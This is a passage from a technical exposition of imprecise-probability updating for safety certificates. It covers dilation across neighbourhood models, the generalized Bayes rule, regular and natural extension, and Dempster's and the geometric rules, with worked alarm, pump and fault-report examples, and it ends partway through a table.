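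$$\varepsilon > \max\left\{\frac{d}{R(H)R(\text{not } E)},\; \frac{d}{R(\text{not } H)R(E)},\; \frac{-d}{R(\text{not } H)R(\text{not } E)},\; \frac{-d}{R(H)R(E)}\right\}.$$

If $H$ and $E$ are independent in the base distribution, $d$ is zero and any positive $\varepsilon$ causes dilation.

For rare harm, the condition is very hard to meet. The prior interval in the example is 0.00999–0.01099. When the alarm sounds half the time, the two base posteriors are equally far from 0.01 on opposite sides, so both can lie inside the interval only if each is within 0.00001 of 0.01. Such a close match would be a remarkable coincidence in nature, but it is quite common in models because modellers often assume independence where they know of no connection.

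The harm bound rises under much weaker conditions than dilation requires, because the base posteriors only have to stay below 0.01099. Suppose they are 0.0105 after an alarm and 0.0095 after silence. The harm bound then rises either way, to 0.0125 or 0.0115. This is not dilation, because the lower end also rises after an alarm, to about 0.0105. Testing only for dilation would therefore miss most of the cases in which a contamination class is certain to raise the harm bound.

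An alarm with a well-established link to harm behaves differently. Suppose it sounds one time in ten under the base distribution, and the base probability of harm is 0.091 after an alarm and 0.001 after silence. Silence then lowers the harm bound from 0.011 to about 0.0021.

The total variation neighbourhood, which contains every distribution within $\varepsilon$ of $R$ on every event, gives similar results. As long as neither end reaches 0 or 1, the interval for harm is $R(H) \pm \varepsilon$, and after $E$ it is

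$$\frac{R(H \cap E) \pm \varepsilon}{R(E)}.$$

With the same $\varepsilon$ and base distribution, observing the alarm that sounds half the time widens the interval for the probability of harm from 0.009–0.011 to 0.008–0.012, whether or not the alarm sounds.

Pelessoni and Vicig (2021), in *Dilation properties of coherent Nearly-Linear models*, treat both neighbourhoods as members of a larger family. In a nearly-linear model, the bounds are linear functions of the base probability with cut-offs at 0 and 1:

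$$\underline{P}(H) = \max\{bR(H) + a,\, 0\}, \qquad \overline{P}(H) = \min\{bR(H) + 1 - a - b,\, 1\}.$$

The contamination class has $a = 0$ and $b = 1 - \varepsilon$, and the total variation neighbourhood has $a = -\varepsilon$ and $b = 1$. The pari-mutuel model is another member, with $a = -\delta$ and $b = 1 + \delta$, so its harm bound is the base probability increased by a fixed percentage.

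Pelessoni and Vicig show that the comparison with the base distribution works throughout this family. If no bound reaches a cut-off, dilation in the looser sense occurs exactly when $R(H \mid \text{not } B)$ lies within the prior interval for every observation $B$ in the partition. Cut-offs make dilation easier. With $\delta = 0.1$ and the alarm that sounds half the time, the pari-mutuel interval widens from 0–0.011 to 0–0.0122. Its lower end is already at 0, so only the upper end has to rise for the interval to dilate.

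### Neighbourhoods that never dilate

A density-ratio neighbourhood limits errors in the base distribution by a factor. It contains every distribution $P$ for which the ratio of the probabilities of any two outcomes differs from the same ratio under $R$ by a factor of at most $k$. The distribution that makes harm most probable multiplies every outcome in $H$ by $k$ relative to the outcomes outside it. The ends of the interval are therefore easiest to write as odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence:

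$$\overline{\text{odds}}(H) = k \cdot \frac{R(H)}{R(\text{not } H)}, \qquad \underline{\text{odds}}(H) = \frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{R(H)}{R(\text{not } H)}.$$

Conditioning on $E$ removes the outcomes outside $E$ but leaves the probability ratios among the rest unchanged, so the same formulas hold after $E$ with $R(H \mid E)$ in place of $R(H)$. If $E$ doubles the base odds of harm, it doubles the odds at both ends of the interval, and if it leaves the base odds unchanged, neither end moves. The two ends always move in the same direction or both stay fixed, so dilation is impossible for every event and every partition.

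A comparison shows how much the type of neighbourhood matters. Suppose a dial has $n$ equally likely positions that are independent of harm in the base distribution. Let $R(H)$ be 0.01, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.001 and let $k$ be 1.1, so that all three neighbourhoods start with a harm bound of 0.0110. After any reading of the dial, the harm bound is:

| Positions on the dial | Contamination | Total variation | Density ratio |
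|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 | 0.0110 |
| 10 | 0.0198 | 0.0200 | 0.0110 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.0110 |
| 1,000 | 0.505 | 1 | 0.0110 |

The density-ratio set also contains distributions under which harm and the dial are dependent, in either direction. It avoids dilation because any distribution in the set with strong dependence must also have a shifted prior probability of harm.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman prove that, under a symmetry condition, these are the only neighbourhoods of the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 that are immune to dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld restate the theorem for any closed convex set of bounded probability densities, other than the uniform density alone, that is closed under rearrangement. Closed under rearrangement means that if a density $f$ is in the set, so is every density $g$ that exceeds each level $t$ on a region of the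 same total length as $f$ does. Such a set is immune if and only if, for some $k$, it consists of exactly those densities whose highest value is at most $k$ times their lowest, ignoring regions of length zero. All the common neighbourhoods satisfy the symmetry condition. Shrinking a neighbourhood of the wrong shape therefore does not make it immune. For example, a contamination class around the uniform distribution dilates some event however small $\varepsilon$ is, because the interval always contains events that are independent under the uniform distribution.

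The result about coins does not contradict this theorem, because a coin cannot be exactly fair under every member of a density-ratio neighbourhood with $k$ greater than 1. In such a neighbourhood, only events with base probability 0 or 1 have exact probabilities.

A density-ratio neighbourhood's immunity to dilation depends on the strong assumption that the base distribution is right to within a factor of $k$ about every outcome, including the rarest. An engineer often can't vouch for that when harm is combined with an unusual reading. Any outcome with zero probability under the base distribution has zero probability throughout the neighbourhood, so a failure that the modeller never thought of adds nothing to the harm bound. A contamination class allows for such failures. Choosing a density-ratio neighbourhood merely to avoid dilation would assume away the doubt that caused the dilation.

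### How much the interval widens

Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman defined a measure of the extent of dilation in 1994 and returned to it in *Divisive conditioning* (1997). The measure is the smallest increase in width over the possible observations:

$$\Delta = \min_i \left[\overline{P}(H \mid B_i) - \underline{P}(H \mid B_i)\right] - \left[\overline{P}(H) - \underline{P}(H)\right].$$

In a contamination class, the width after $B$ is $\varepsilon / ((1-\varepsilon)R(B) + \varepsilon)$ as long as neither end reaches 0 or 1, so the most probable observation widens the interval least. Pelessoni and Vicig show that the same holds for the other nearly-linear models they study, where the width is

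$$\frac{1 - b - 2a}{bR(B) + 1 - b}.$$

For the contaminated model with an alarm that sounds half the time, $\Delta$ is about 0.001, which doubles the original width. For the alarm that sounds with probability 0.01, $\Delta$ is only about 0.00001 because silence hardly widens the interval, yet the harm bound rises about ninefold if the alarm sounds. $\Delta$ measures the widening that is certain to occur, but the rare large increases may matter more for a certificate.

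Pedersen and Wheeler object that $\Delta$ can be positive without dilation. In Nielsen and Stewart's counterexample, the interval is 0.375 wide before the observation and either 0.561 or 0.868 wide after it, so $\Delta$ is about 0.19 although the interval doesn't dilate. Pedersen and Wheeler multiply their own measures by an indicator meant to be 1 when dilation occurs and 0 otherwise. But the indicator relies on the condition that Nielsen and Stewart refuted, and it also equals 1 in the counterexample.

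The interval's width is a poor guide to the harm bound. Pelessoni and Vicig prove that if $b$ is less than 1 and no bound reaches a cut-off, every observation widens the interval, whether or not the interval dilates. Their result covers contamination classes. With the well-tested alarm above, for example, silence widens the interval from 0.0010 to 0.0011 but cuts the harm bound by four-fifths.

In a contamination class, an operator cannot rely on avoiding dilation by recording observations less finely. If a finite partition with three or more observations dilates an event, and no relevant probability is extreme, then some coarser partition formed by merging observations also dilates it. If the base distribution makes harm independent of every observation, every coarser partition dilates except the trivial one that merges everything. Merging does reduce the dilation, however. In the table,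 going from a hundred positions to two lowers the harm bound after a reading from 0.100 to 0.0120.

### When the whole set spreads out

Dilation concerns the interval for one event. In the discussion of Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, Goutis asked whether some measure of overall uncertainty could also increase whatever the observation, and they had no answer. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* studies one such measure. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

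$$d(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The diameter of a credal set is the largest distance between any two of its members, or the supremum if there is no largest. A partition distends the set if the diameter increases whichever of its cells is observed.

A set can dilate without distending. Suppose two distributions give an event $G$ probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and both treat a fair coin as independent of $G$. Let $E$ be the event that $G$ occurs if and only if the coin lands heads. Both distributions give $E$ a probability of 0.5 before the toss. Once the outcome is known, one gives it 0.1 and the other 0.9, so the set strictly dilates. It does not distend, because its diameter, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event, is 0.8 both before and after the toss.

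The reverse can happen as well. Here are two distributions over four outcomes, with an observation that reveals whether the outcome is one of the first two:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution $P$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Distribution $Q$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The diameter starts at 0.1. It increases to 0.167 if we learn that the outcome is one of the first two, and to 0.107 if we learn that it is one of the other two. The set therefore distends, but no partition of the four outcomes dilates any event. For $P_1$ and $P_2$ above, dilation and distention occur together, and the diameter increases from 0.29 to about 0.30 or 0.46.

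Whether overall uncertainty has increased also depends on how it is measured. In the four-outcome example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common way to compare distributions, falls whichever observation is made, from 0.069 to either 0.057 or 0.035.

Distention alone does not determine whether a certificate about one specified harm still holds, because the members of a set can move apart on other events while the harm bound stays the same or falls. Distention matters more when a group has to agree about many events at once. If the group's members must come within some tolerance of one another before they can act, whoever chooses the experiment could pick one that pushes them further apart whatever its result.

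## Conditioning every distribution: the generalized Bayes rule and regular extension

Every updated interval so far comes from one procedure, the generalized Bayes rule. For a harmful event $H$ and an observation $E$ to which every member of the credal set gives positive probability, it returns the lowest and highest of the members' posteriors:

$$\underline{P}(H \mid E) = \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \frac{P(H \cap E)}{P(E)}, \qquad \overline{P}(H \mid E) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \frac{P(H \cap E)}{P(E)}.$$

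The conditioned distributions form a new credal set, which can serve as the starting point for the next observation.

The numerator and denominator of the ratio must come from the same distribution. Suppose one engineer gives an alarm probability 0.5 and "harm and alarm" probability 0.01, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.001. Their posteriors for harm are 0.02 and 0.01, so the upper bound on the probability of harm after an alarm is 0.02. Dividing the highest probability of "harm and alarm" by the lowest probability of an alarm would give 0.1, which neither engineer believes.

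One can also find the bound without maximizing a ratio. For a trial value $\mu$, compute the largest value of $P(H \cap E) - \mu P(E)$ over the set. It is positive if some member's posterior is above $\mu$, and negative if every posterior is below $\mu$ by some margin. The harm bound after $E$ is therefore the $\mu$ that solves

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \left[P(H \cap E) - \mu P(E)\right] = 0.$$

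For the untested alarm that sounds half the time, $P(H \cap E)$ is at most 0.01, so the left side is $0.01 - 0.5\mu$. It is zero at $\mu = 0.02$, the bound found earlier.

### Walley's argument from betting prices

Walley's case for the rule rests on an equation of this kind. In *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon explain that he interprets upper and lower probabilities as prices. If someone's upper probability of harm is 0.01, they are willing to sell, at any price above 0.01, a ticket that pays 1 if harm occurs. Their upper probability after an alarm is the price above which they would sell the same ticket once they learn that the alarm has sounded and nothing else.

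Planning to sell a bet on harm only if the alarm sounds has the same payoffs as agreeing the sale beforehand and cancelling it if the alarm stays silent. At price $x$, the seller's expected gain is $xP(E) - P(H \cap E)$, which for the untested alarm is at worst $0.5x - 0.01$. Suppose the operator announces an upper probability of 0.015 after an alarm. They must then sell at 0.016, where their expected gain could be as low as −0.002, so they are committed to a bet that their earlier judgments don't support. If they announce 0.03 instead, they needn't sell at 0.025, although their earlier judgments guarantee an expected gain of at least 0.0025 at that price. The only upper probability that avoids both conflicts is 0.02, the price at which the worst-case expected gain is zero.

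Walley called this requirement joint coherence and proved that exactly one conditional price satisfies it when the lower probability of the observation is positive. The argument is strong for bets agreed in advance, but weaker for someone who has made no such bets and is deciding whether to keep to those prices after the alarm sounds, because it assumes that the two sets of prices should match.

### A formula for belief functions

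The optimization has a closed-form solution for an important family of credal sets, those described by belief functions. A belief function, the basic tool of the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, assigns probability to groups of outcomes without dividing it among the outcomes in each group. Suppose a laboratory has damaged logs from ten trials. Two logs record harm and two record a safe finish. Three show only that the trial ended in either harm or an abort, and three show only that it ended in either a stall or an abort. The probability that a randomly picked trial ended in harm is therefore between 0.2 and 0.5.

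Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, a paper that IBM first circulated as a report in 1989, prove that the generalized Bayes rule then gives

$$\underline{P}(H \mid E) = \frac{\underline{P}(H \cap E)}{\underline{P}(H \cap E) + \overline{P}(E \setminus H)}, \qquad \overline{P}(H \mid E) = \frac{\overline{P}(H \cap E)}{\overline{P}(H \cap E) + \underline{P}(E \setminus H)},$$

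where $E \setminus H$ means that $E$ occurs without harm. If the trial did not end in an abort, the harm bound is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. The worst case counts the three "harm or abort" trials as harm and the three "stall or abort" trials as aborts, which leaves five harmful trials out of seven. The formula works because a single distribution can make "harm and $E$" as probable as possible and "$E$ without harm" as improbable as possible.

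Fagin and Halpern found that the formula had already appeared in several papers, including one by Arthur Dempster from 1967. Their main new result was that the updated bounds again form a belief function. Gong and Meng report that Jean-Yves Jaffray's 1992 paper shows how the update changes the probabilities assigned to groups of outcomes. The formulas for contamination classes in the previous section are a special case, in which the fraction $\varepsilon$ is assigned to the group of all outcomes.

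Miranda and Montes (2013), in *Coherent updating of 2-monotone previsions*, use the same formula for a wider class of models. A lower probability is 2-monotone if, for all events $A$ and $B$,

$$\underline{P}(A \cup B) + \underline{P}(A \cap B) \ge \underline{P}(A) + \underline{P}(B).$$

Outside this class the formula can fail, as their example with four outcomes shows. One distribution gives the outcomes probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the other gives each 0.25. Both make the first two outcomes equally probable, so once we know that one of those two occurred, the first has probability exactly 1/2. The formula instead gives an interval from 1/3 to 2/3. Such errors can only make the interval too wide, because the ratio for the upper end uses the largest possible numerator and adds the smallest possible amount to it in the denominator. A certificate that relies on the formula is therefore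 still valid, but using the formula may rule out a certificate that the exact calculation would allow.

Updating only the upper and lower probabilities after each observation can also make the bounds too wide. Suppose the laboratory learns that its trial did not abort, keeps only those bounds, and then learns that the trial did not stall either. After the first update, the upper probability of harm is 0.71 and the lower probability of a safe finish is 0.2, so the formula gives a new harm bound of 0.71/(0.71 + 0.2), or about 0.78. But with aborts and stalls both excluded, the logs allow at most five harmful trials for every two safe ones, so the correct bound is still 0.71. The formula gives a higher figure because it combines the harm bound from a case with seven remaining trials and the safe-finish bound from a case with ten. Fagin and Halpern point out that updating only the bounds can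 also make the result depend on the order of the observations. To avoid this, the laboratory has to keep the whole credal set, or go back to the original set and condition on everything observed so far.

### Why no test can promise a lower harm bound

An updating rule should at least avoid sure loss. Suppose an operator's upper probability of harm is 0.02, and a rule would raise the lower probability to 0.03 whatever a test showed. Before the test, the operator would accept 0.021 to sell a ticket that pays 1 if harm occurs. After the test, the operator would pay 0.029 to buy an identical ticket. The payouts cancel, so the operator loses 0.008 whatever happens.

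The generalized Bayes rule cannot lead to this. As the earlier argument about narrowing showed, the harm bound cannot fall after every observation in a finite partition $B_1, \dots, B_n$. In symbols, if $P^*$ is a member of a closed credal set that gives harm its highest prior probability, then

$$\overline{P}(H) = \sum_i P^*(B_i)\,P^*(H \mid B_i) \;\le\; \sum_i P^*(B_i)\,\overline{P}(H \mid B_i) \;\le\; \max_i \overline{P}(H \mid B_i).$$

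The first inequality holds because $P^*$ is a member of the set. In the same way, the lower end cannot rise after every observation. Sure loss is therefore impossible, because it would require the whole interval to move above its old position after every observation, or below it after every observation. Strict contraction is also impossible, because it would require both ends to move inward every time. Gong and Meng prove the result for countably infinite partitions as well.

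No test can therefore be guaranteed in advance to lower the harm bound, and if $P^*$ gives every result positive probability, a test that can lower the bound must also be able to raise it. If the bound falls after one result, the probability of harm under $P^*$ must also fall below its prior value after that result, so it must rise above its prior value after some other result. For example, suppose the harm bound is 0.02, a pass has probability 0.9 under $P^*$, and a pass would lower the bound to 0.01. A failure must then raise it to at least 0.11, because 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02. These limits apply only to observation, so an inspection that always ends in a repair may be certain to lower the bound, because the repair changes the machine.

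If an engineer shows that the harm bound is at most 0.01 under each of several conditions, exactly one of which must hold, the inequality also implies that the harm bound is at most 0.01 overall. Fagin and Halpern present the matching fact about lower probabilities as a version of the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made a foundation of decision theory. The converse fails because dilation can raise the harm bound above 0.01 under every condition even when it is at most 0.01 overall.

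### Why a vacuous interval stays vacuous

Learning from complete ignorance is difficult under this rule. Gong and Meng prove that if the interval for harm runs from 0 to 1, and the lower probability of $E$ is positive, then the interval after $E$ also runs from 0 to 1. They state the theorem for 2-monotone models, but for this rule the proof needs only a closed credal set. Such a set has one member that gives harm probability 1 and another that gives it probability 0. Both give $E$ positive probability, so conditioning on $E$ leaves their probabilities of harm unchanged.

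Even strong evidence can leave a prior interval of 0 to 1 unchanged. Suppose a test is right nine times in ten, whether or not a machine has a dangerous fault, and repeated tests are independent given the machine's condition. If the prior interval for a fault is 0 to 1, the upper bound is still 1 after a thousand clean tests. If the prior upper bound is 0.99, it falls to about 0.12 after three clean tests and to 0.0017 after five. An analyst who wants to learn from such tests must therefore set the prior upper bound below 1, though it can still be close to 1.

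An inspection that can never miss a fault shows that the condition on $E$ is necessary. A clean result has probability 0 under the distribution that makes a fault certain, so its lower probability is 0 and the generalized Bayes rule, as stated so far, doesn't apply. But every distribution that allows a clean result assigns probability 0 to a fault after that result, so common sense suggests that the analyst should be certain there is no fault.

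### Observations with zero probability in part of the set

When some members of a credal set give the observation probability 0, Bayes' rule gives them no posterior, because it would require dividing by zero. There are two standard ways to continue. Natural extension returns the vacuous interval whenever the lower probability of $E$ is 0, unless $E$ already guarantees harm or rules it out. Regular extension drops the members that give $E$ probability 0 and conditions the others:

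$$\overline{R}(H \mid E) = \sup\left\{\frac{P(H \cap E)}{P(E)} : P \in \mathcal{P},\; P(E) > 0\right\},$$

with the infimum for the lower end. If the upper probability of $E$ is also 0, no members are left, and this method gives the vacuous interval too. If every member gives $E$ positive probability, both methods agree with the generalized Bayes rule.

Natural extension can give the widest possible interval where regular extension gives a single number. Let $E$ be the failure of a cooling pump, with a probability anywhere from 0 to 0.2, and suppose that the probability of harm given that failure, $P(H \mid E)$, is 0.3 in every distribution where it is defined. Natural extension gives an interval of 0 to 1 for harm after a pump failure, because one distribution in the set gives the failure probability 0. Regular extension gives exactly 0.3. If the lower limit on the probability of failure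 were one in a billion instead of 0, both methods would give 0.3.

The vacuous answer seems excessive here, and the same problem arises with ordinary continuous quantities. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) gives the example of two quantities with a joint normal distribution. Every exact value of the first has probability 0, yet once we know its value, the second still has a normal distribution rather than a vacuous one.

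Joint coherence does not determine whether to use natural or regular extension. Miranda (2008), in *Updating coherent previsions on finite spaces*, proves that when there are finitely many outcomes and every possible observation has positive upper probability, natural extension is the least informative coherent update and regular extension the most informative. After a pump failure, the coherent bounds include 0 to 1, exactly 0.3, and intermediate intervals such as 0.2 to 0.5. The price equation allows all of these because, under the distribution in which the pump never fails, the bet is always cancelled, so its expected gain is 0 whatever the price.

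### What supports regular extension

Walley's justification adds an assumption about which bets a person accepts. De Cooman and Zaffalon report it as saying that regular extension is appropriate for someone who accepts a bet exactly when its expected gain is never negative in the credal set and is positive for at least one member. Suppose the person can buy, for 0.29, a ticket that pays 1 if harm occurs, with the sale cancelled if the pump doesn't fail. The expected gain is $0.01 \times P(E)$, which runs from 0 to 0.002. The person accepts this bet and, by similar reasoning, would sell the ticket for 0.31, so their price after a failure must be 0.3. Someone who insists on a positive expected gain under every member would refuse both bets.

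Another justification treats the credal set as a list of candidates for one correct distribution. If $E$ has occurred, any candidate that gave it probability 0 was wrong, so the analyst removes it and conditions the rest on $E$. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) suggests that this simple reading may explain why so many researchers have adopted regular extension.

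Grove and Halpern (2009), in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, try to justify conditioning every distribution without appealing to bets. For a single distribution, Bas van Fraassen had derived Bayesian conditioning from two requirements: the evidence must end up with probability 1, and the result must not depend on how finely one describes the possible outcomes. With sets of distributions, many other procedures also meet both requirements. One of them, constraining, keeps only the distributions that already gave the evidence probability 1. Grove and Halpern need seven postulates to single out the procedure that drops members with $P(E) = 0$ and conditions the others. One postulate requires the update of a set to consist of the separate updates of its members. This excludes any rule that compares members by how well they predicted the evidence, so it comes close to assuming the conclusion.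 Grove and Halpern call their list less compelling than van Fraassen's.

These justifications are strongest when there are finitely many possible outcomes. Miranda notes that when there are infinitely many, regular extension may not be coherent with the original credal set, even when some other update is coherent with it.

### Dilation under regular extension

Regular extension doesn't prevent dilation. Where every member gives every observation positive probability, it is the generalized Bayes rule, so all the earlier examples of dilation remain. It can also dilate when the lower probability of every observation is 0. Gong and Meng discuss an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman in which a boxer is about to fight a wrestler and somebody tosses a fair coin. Nobody knows who is likely to win, or whether the fight is connected to the coin. A witness then reports whether "the coin landed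 heads" and "the boxer won" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. A match means heads if the boxer is certain to win, and tails if the wrestler is. Regular extension therefore widens the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the interval from 0 to 1, whether or not the witness reports a match.

For 2-monotone models, regular extension is often no more informative than natural extension. Miranda and Montes show that if the lower probability of $E$ is 0 and its upper probability is positive, regular extension returns every distribution on those outcomes in $E$ that have positive upper probability. The interval for harm is then 0 to 1, exactly 0 or exactly 1. This is why the total variation neighbourhood gave a harm bound of 1 for the dial with a thousand positions in the earlier comparison of neighbourhoods. Each position had a base probability of 0.001, equal to $\varepsilon$,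 so its lower probability was 0. The result doesn't apply to the pump example because that model isn't 2-monotone. Its credal set fixes the ratio between two probabilities, a constraint that upper and lower probabilities of events don't capture.

A missing observation can have the same effect. In an example from De Cooman and Zaffalon, a patient has a disease with probability 0.01 and takes a perfect test, but the result is missing. If results go missing for reasons unrelated to the disease, the probability stays at 0.01. If nobody knows why they go missing, it could be that only positive results do, or only negative ones, so regular extension gives an interval of 0 to 1. The example shows that the credal set has to describe how observations reach the analyst as well as what they are about. It isn't a case of dilation, because a result that did arrive would show whether the patient has the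 disease.

### The risk of dropping distributions

An analyst who drops a distribution because it ruled out the observation also loses its other information. Suppose one engineer thinks an alarm is impossible because of how the sensor works, and puts the probability of harm at 0.05. Another gives the alarm a probability of 0.2 and puts the probability of harm at 0.01, whether or not the alarm sounds. The upper bound on the probability of harm is then 0.05. If the alarm sounds, regular extension removes the first engineer's distribution and the bound falls to 0.01, even though that engineer may have been wrong only about the sensor. If they had given the alarm a probability of one in a billion, independent of harm, the bound would have stayed at 0.05.

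So the result depends on whether a modeller wrote zero or a very small number, and few modellers make that choice carefully. Natural extension doesn't drop the first engineer's distribution, but its upper bound jumps from 0.05 to 1 when the small number becomes 0. For a certificate, an upward jump is a safer mistake than a downward one, but a bound of 1 makes the certificate useless.

Replacing every zero with a small positive number does not always solve the problem. If the analyst of the cooling pump allows a contamination $\varepsilon$ of the credal set, the member in which the pump never fails can be changed to give "failure and harm" probability $\varepsilon$. Its posterior probability of harm after a failure is then 1. Putting the contamination on "failure without harm" instead makes that posterior 0, so regular extension returns 0 to 1 for any positive $\varepsilon$. The exact answer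 of 0.3 depended on complete trust in the ratio of "failure and harm" to "failure".

That trust may be justified if the figure of 0.3 comes from its own evidence, such as tests in which engineers deliberately stopped the pump. Miranda and Zaffalon (2009), in *Natural Extension as a Limit of Regular Extensions*, show how to use such evidence when there are finitely many outcomes. They treat conditional probabilities as separate judgments, relax every judgment slightly, apply regular extension, and let the relaxation shrink to 0. The limit is the natural extension of all the judgments together. For the pump, the relaxed intervals run from $0.3 - \varepsilon$ to $0.3 + \varepsilon$ and shrink to 0.3, so natural extension also gives 0.3 if the analyst states the conditional probability separately. It gives 0 to 1 only if the analyst incorporates that figure into a set of joint distributions and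 then conditions the set alone. Miranda and Zaffalon argue that most approaches in the literature lose information in this way.

### What the bounds cost to compute

If a credal set consists of a short list of distributions and their mixtures, it is easy to condition each listed distribution and take the highest posterior. If linear constraints define the set, dividing every probability by $P(E)$ turns maximizing the ratio into a linear program, which computers solve well. But the program has one variable for each joint outcome, so a system with 30 yes-or-no components requires more than a billion variables.

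A Bayesian network avoids listing all the joint outcomes by representing a large distribution as a diagram, with a small table of conditional probabilities for each variable. A credal network has the same structure but allows a set of distributions in place of each row of a table. If one local probability increases while the others stay fixed, the posterior probability of harm either only rises or only falls, so the worst case can always be found at the ends of the local intervals. With 30 intervals there are again more than a billion combinations of ends, and the end that gives the worst case for one interval may depend on the ends chosen for the others.

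De Cooman and Zaffalon note that computations are often much harder in credal networks than in Bayesian ones, but they find an exception. They want to classify an object when some observations are missing for unknown reasons. The relevant part of the network contains the class variable, its direct causes and effects in the diagram, and the other direct causes of those effects. If this part has no loops, their algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the input in both kinds of network. The algorithm determines which classes remain possible choices, so it doesn't by itself give bounds on the probability of harm.

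For larger problems, an analyst may have to approximate the harm bound. A search over many distributions may miss the worst case, so the highest posterior it finds can be below the true bound. A certificate needs a figure that is certain not to be too low. The belief-function formula gives one for any credal set in which $\overline{P}(H \cap E)$ is positive, provided that the value used for $\overline{P}(H \cap E)$ is not too low and the value used for $\underline{P}(E \setminus H)$ is not too high.

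## Dempster's rule, the geometric rule and selection by likelihood

To find the harm bound after an observation $E$, the generalized Bayes rule looks for a single distribution that makes the ratio of $P(H \cap E)$ to $P(E)$ as large as possible. Two well-known alternatives choose the top and the bottom of the ratio separately. Dempster's rule uses upper probabilities for both:

$$\overline{P}_D(H \mid E) = \frac{\overline{P}(H \cap E)}{\overline{P}(E)}, \qquad \underline{P}_D(H \mid E) = 1 - \frac{\overline{P}(E \setminus H)}{\overline{P}(E)}.$$

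The geometric rule uses lower probabilities for both:

$$\underline{P}_G(H \mid E) = \frac{\underline{P}(H \cap E)}{\underline{P}(E)}, \qquad \overline{P}_G(H \mid E) = 1 - \frac{\underline{P}(E \setminus H)}{\underline{P}(E)}.$$

In each pair, the second formula follows from the first, because the upper probability of harm and the lower probability of no harm must add up to 1. Dempster's rule requires $\overline{P}(E)$ to be positive, and the geometric rule requires $\underline{P}(E)$ to be positive.

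Arthur Dempster introduced his rule in 1967, and Glenn Shafer's 1976 book made it central to the theory of belief functions. Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the geometric rule as an alternative in 1977.

If every member of the credal set gives $E$ the same probability, all three rules divide by the same number and give the same interval. Every member gives the untested alarm a probability of one half of sounding, so all three rules give 0–0.02 after either reading, and the certificate fails under each of them.

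### What happens to ambiguous records

Belief functions show why the rules sometimes differ. Of the laboratory's ten damaged logs, two record harm, two record a safe finish, three record "harm or abort" and three record "stall or abort", so the probability that a randomly picked trial ended in harm is between 0.2 and 0.5. Suppose we then learn that the trial did not end in a stall.

Gong and Meng compare Dempster's rule to a cookie cutter in the shape of the observation, which cuts away the part of each record that the observation excludes. The three "stall or abort" records become aborts, so all ten trials still count. Between two and five of them ended in harm, so the interval is still 0.2–0.5. The geometric rule keeps only records that already ruled out a stall. The three ambiguous records drop out, which leaves two to five harmful trials out of seven, or 0.29–0.71. The generalized Bayes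 rule allows those three records to be either aborts or stalls, so its interval runs from two in ten to five in seven, or 0.20–0.71.

With a threshold of 0.6, the laboratory could issue a certificate under Dempster's rule but not under the other two. However, the logs are consistent with three stalls and five harmful trials, which would mean harm occurred in five of the seven trials that didn't stall. The records therefore allow a higher figure than Dempster's 0.5.

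### Why both intervals lie inside the generalized Bayes interval

Take a closed credal set whose members all give $E$ positive probability, and let $P^*$ be a member that gives "harm and $E$" its highest probability. Then

$$\overline{P}_D(H \mid E) = \frac{P^*(H \cap E)}{\overline{P}(E)} \;\le\; \frac{P^*(H \cap E)}{P^*(E)} \;\le\; \overline{P}(H \mid E).$$

The first inequality holds because $P^*(E)$ is at most $\overline{P}(E)$, and the second because no member's posterior exceeds the highest one. For the geometric rule, let $P_*$ be a member that gives "harm and $E$" its lowest probability:

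$$\underline{P}_G(H \mid E) = \frac{P_*(H \cap E)}{\underline{P}(E)} \;\ge\; \frac{P_*(H \cap E)}{P_*(E)} \;\ge\; \underline{P}(H \mid E).$$

The same arguments, applied to the absence of harm, cover the other two ends. So if Dempster's rule or the geometric rule dilates an event, the generalized Bayes rule does too.

When one of these rules gives a smaller harm bound than the generalized Bayes rule, the credal set contains a distribution whose posterior probability of harm is above that smaller bound. A certificate based on the smaller bound needs a reason to disregard that distribution.

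The choice of rule can matter a great deal for contaminated models. A contamination class places a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability on the group of all outcomes. Dempster's rule cuts this group down to $E$ and keeps all of $\varepsilon$ there, which gives the same result as the generalized Bayes rule. The geometric rule drops the group because $E$ does not contain it, which leaves exactly the base posterior, $R(H \mid E)$. In the earlier example of an unrelated alarm that sounds one time in a hundred, hearing the alarm raises the harm bound from 0.011 to about 0.10 under Dempster's rule and the generalized Bayes rule. Under the geometric rule, hearing it removes all doubt about the model and lowers the bound to 0.01.

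### The three prisoners as a fault report

In a 1978 review of Shafer's book, Persi Diaconis used the three prisoners problem to question Dempster's rule and asked whether the geometric rule might do better. Gong and Meng's analysis shows that the geometric rule does not. The problem can be recast as a fault report. One of a machine's three components, A, B and C, is faulty, each with probability 1/3, and harm follows only if it is A. A diagnostic correctly names either B or C as sound. If B is faulty, it names C, and if C is faulty, it names B. If A is faulty, it can name either, and it names B with an unknown probability $\delta$.

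Suppose the diagnostic names B. The probability that A is faulty and the diagnostic names B is $\delta/3$, which ranges from 0 to 1/3. The probability that the diagnostic names B is $(1+\delta)/3$, which ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. The generalized Bayes rule divides the first by the second for each $\delta$, so the probability that A is faulty ranges from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule divides the maximum values, 1/3 by 2/3, and the ratio is the same for C, so both bounds for A are 1/2. The geometric rule divides the minimum values, which are 0 and 1/3 for A and 1/3 and 1/3 for C, so both bounds for A are 0. By symmetry, the results are the same if the diagnostic names C.

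| Rule | Probability of harm after either report | Certificate with threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 1/3 | Holds |
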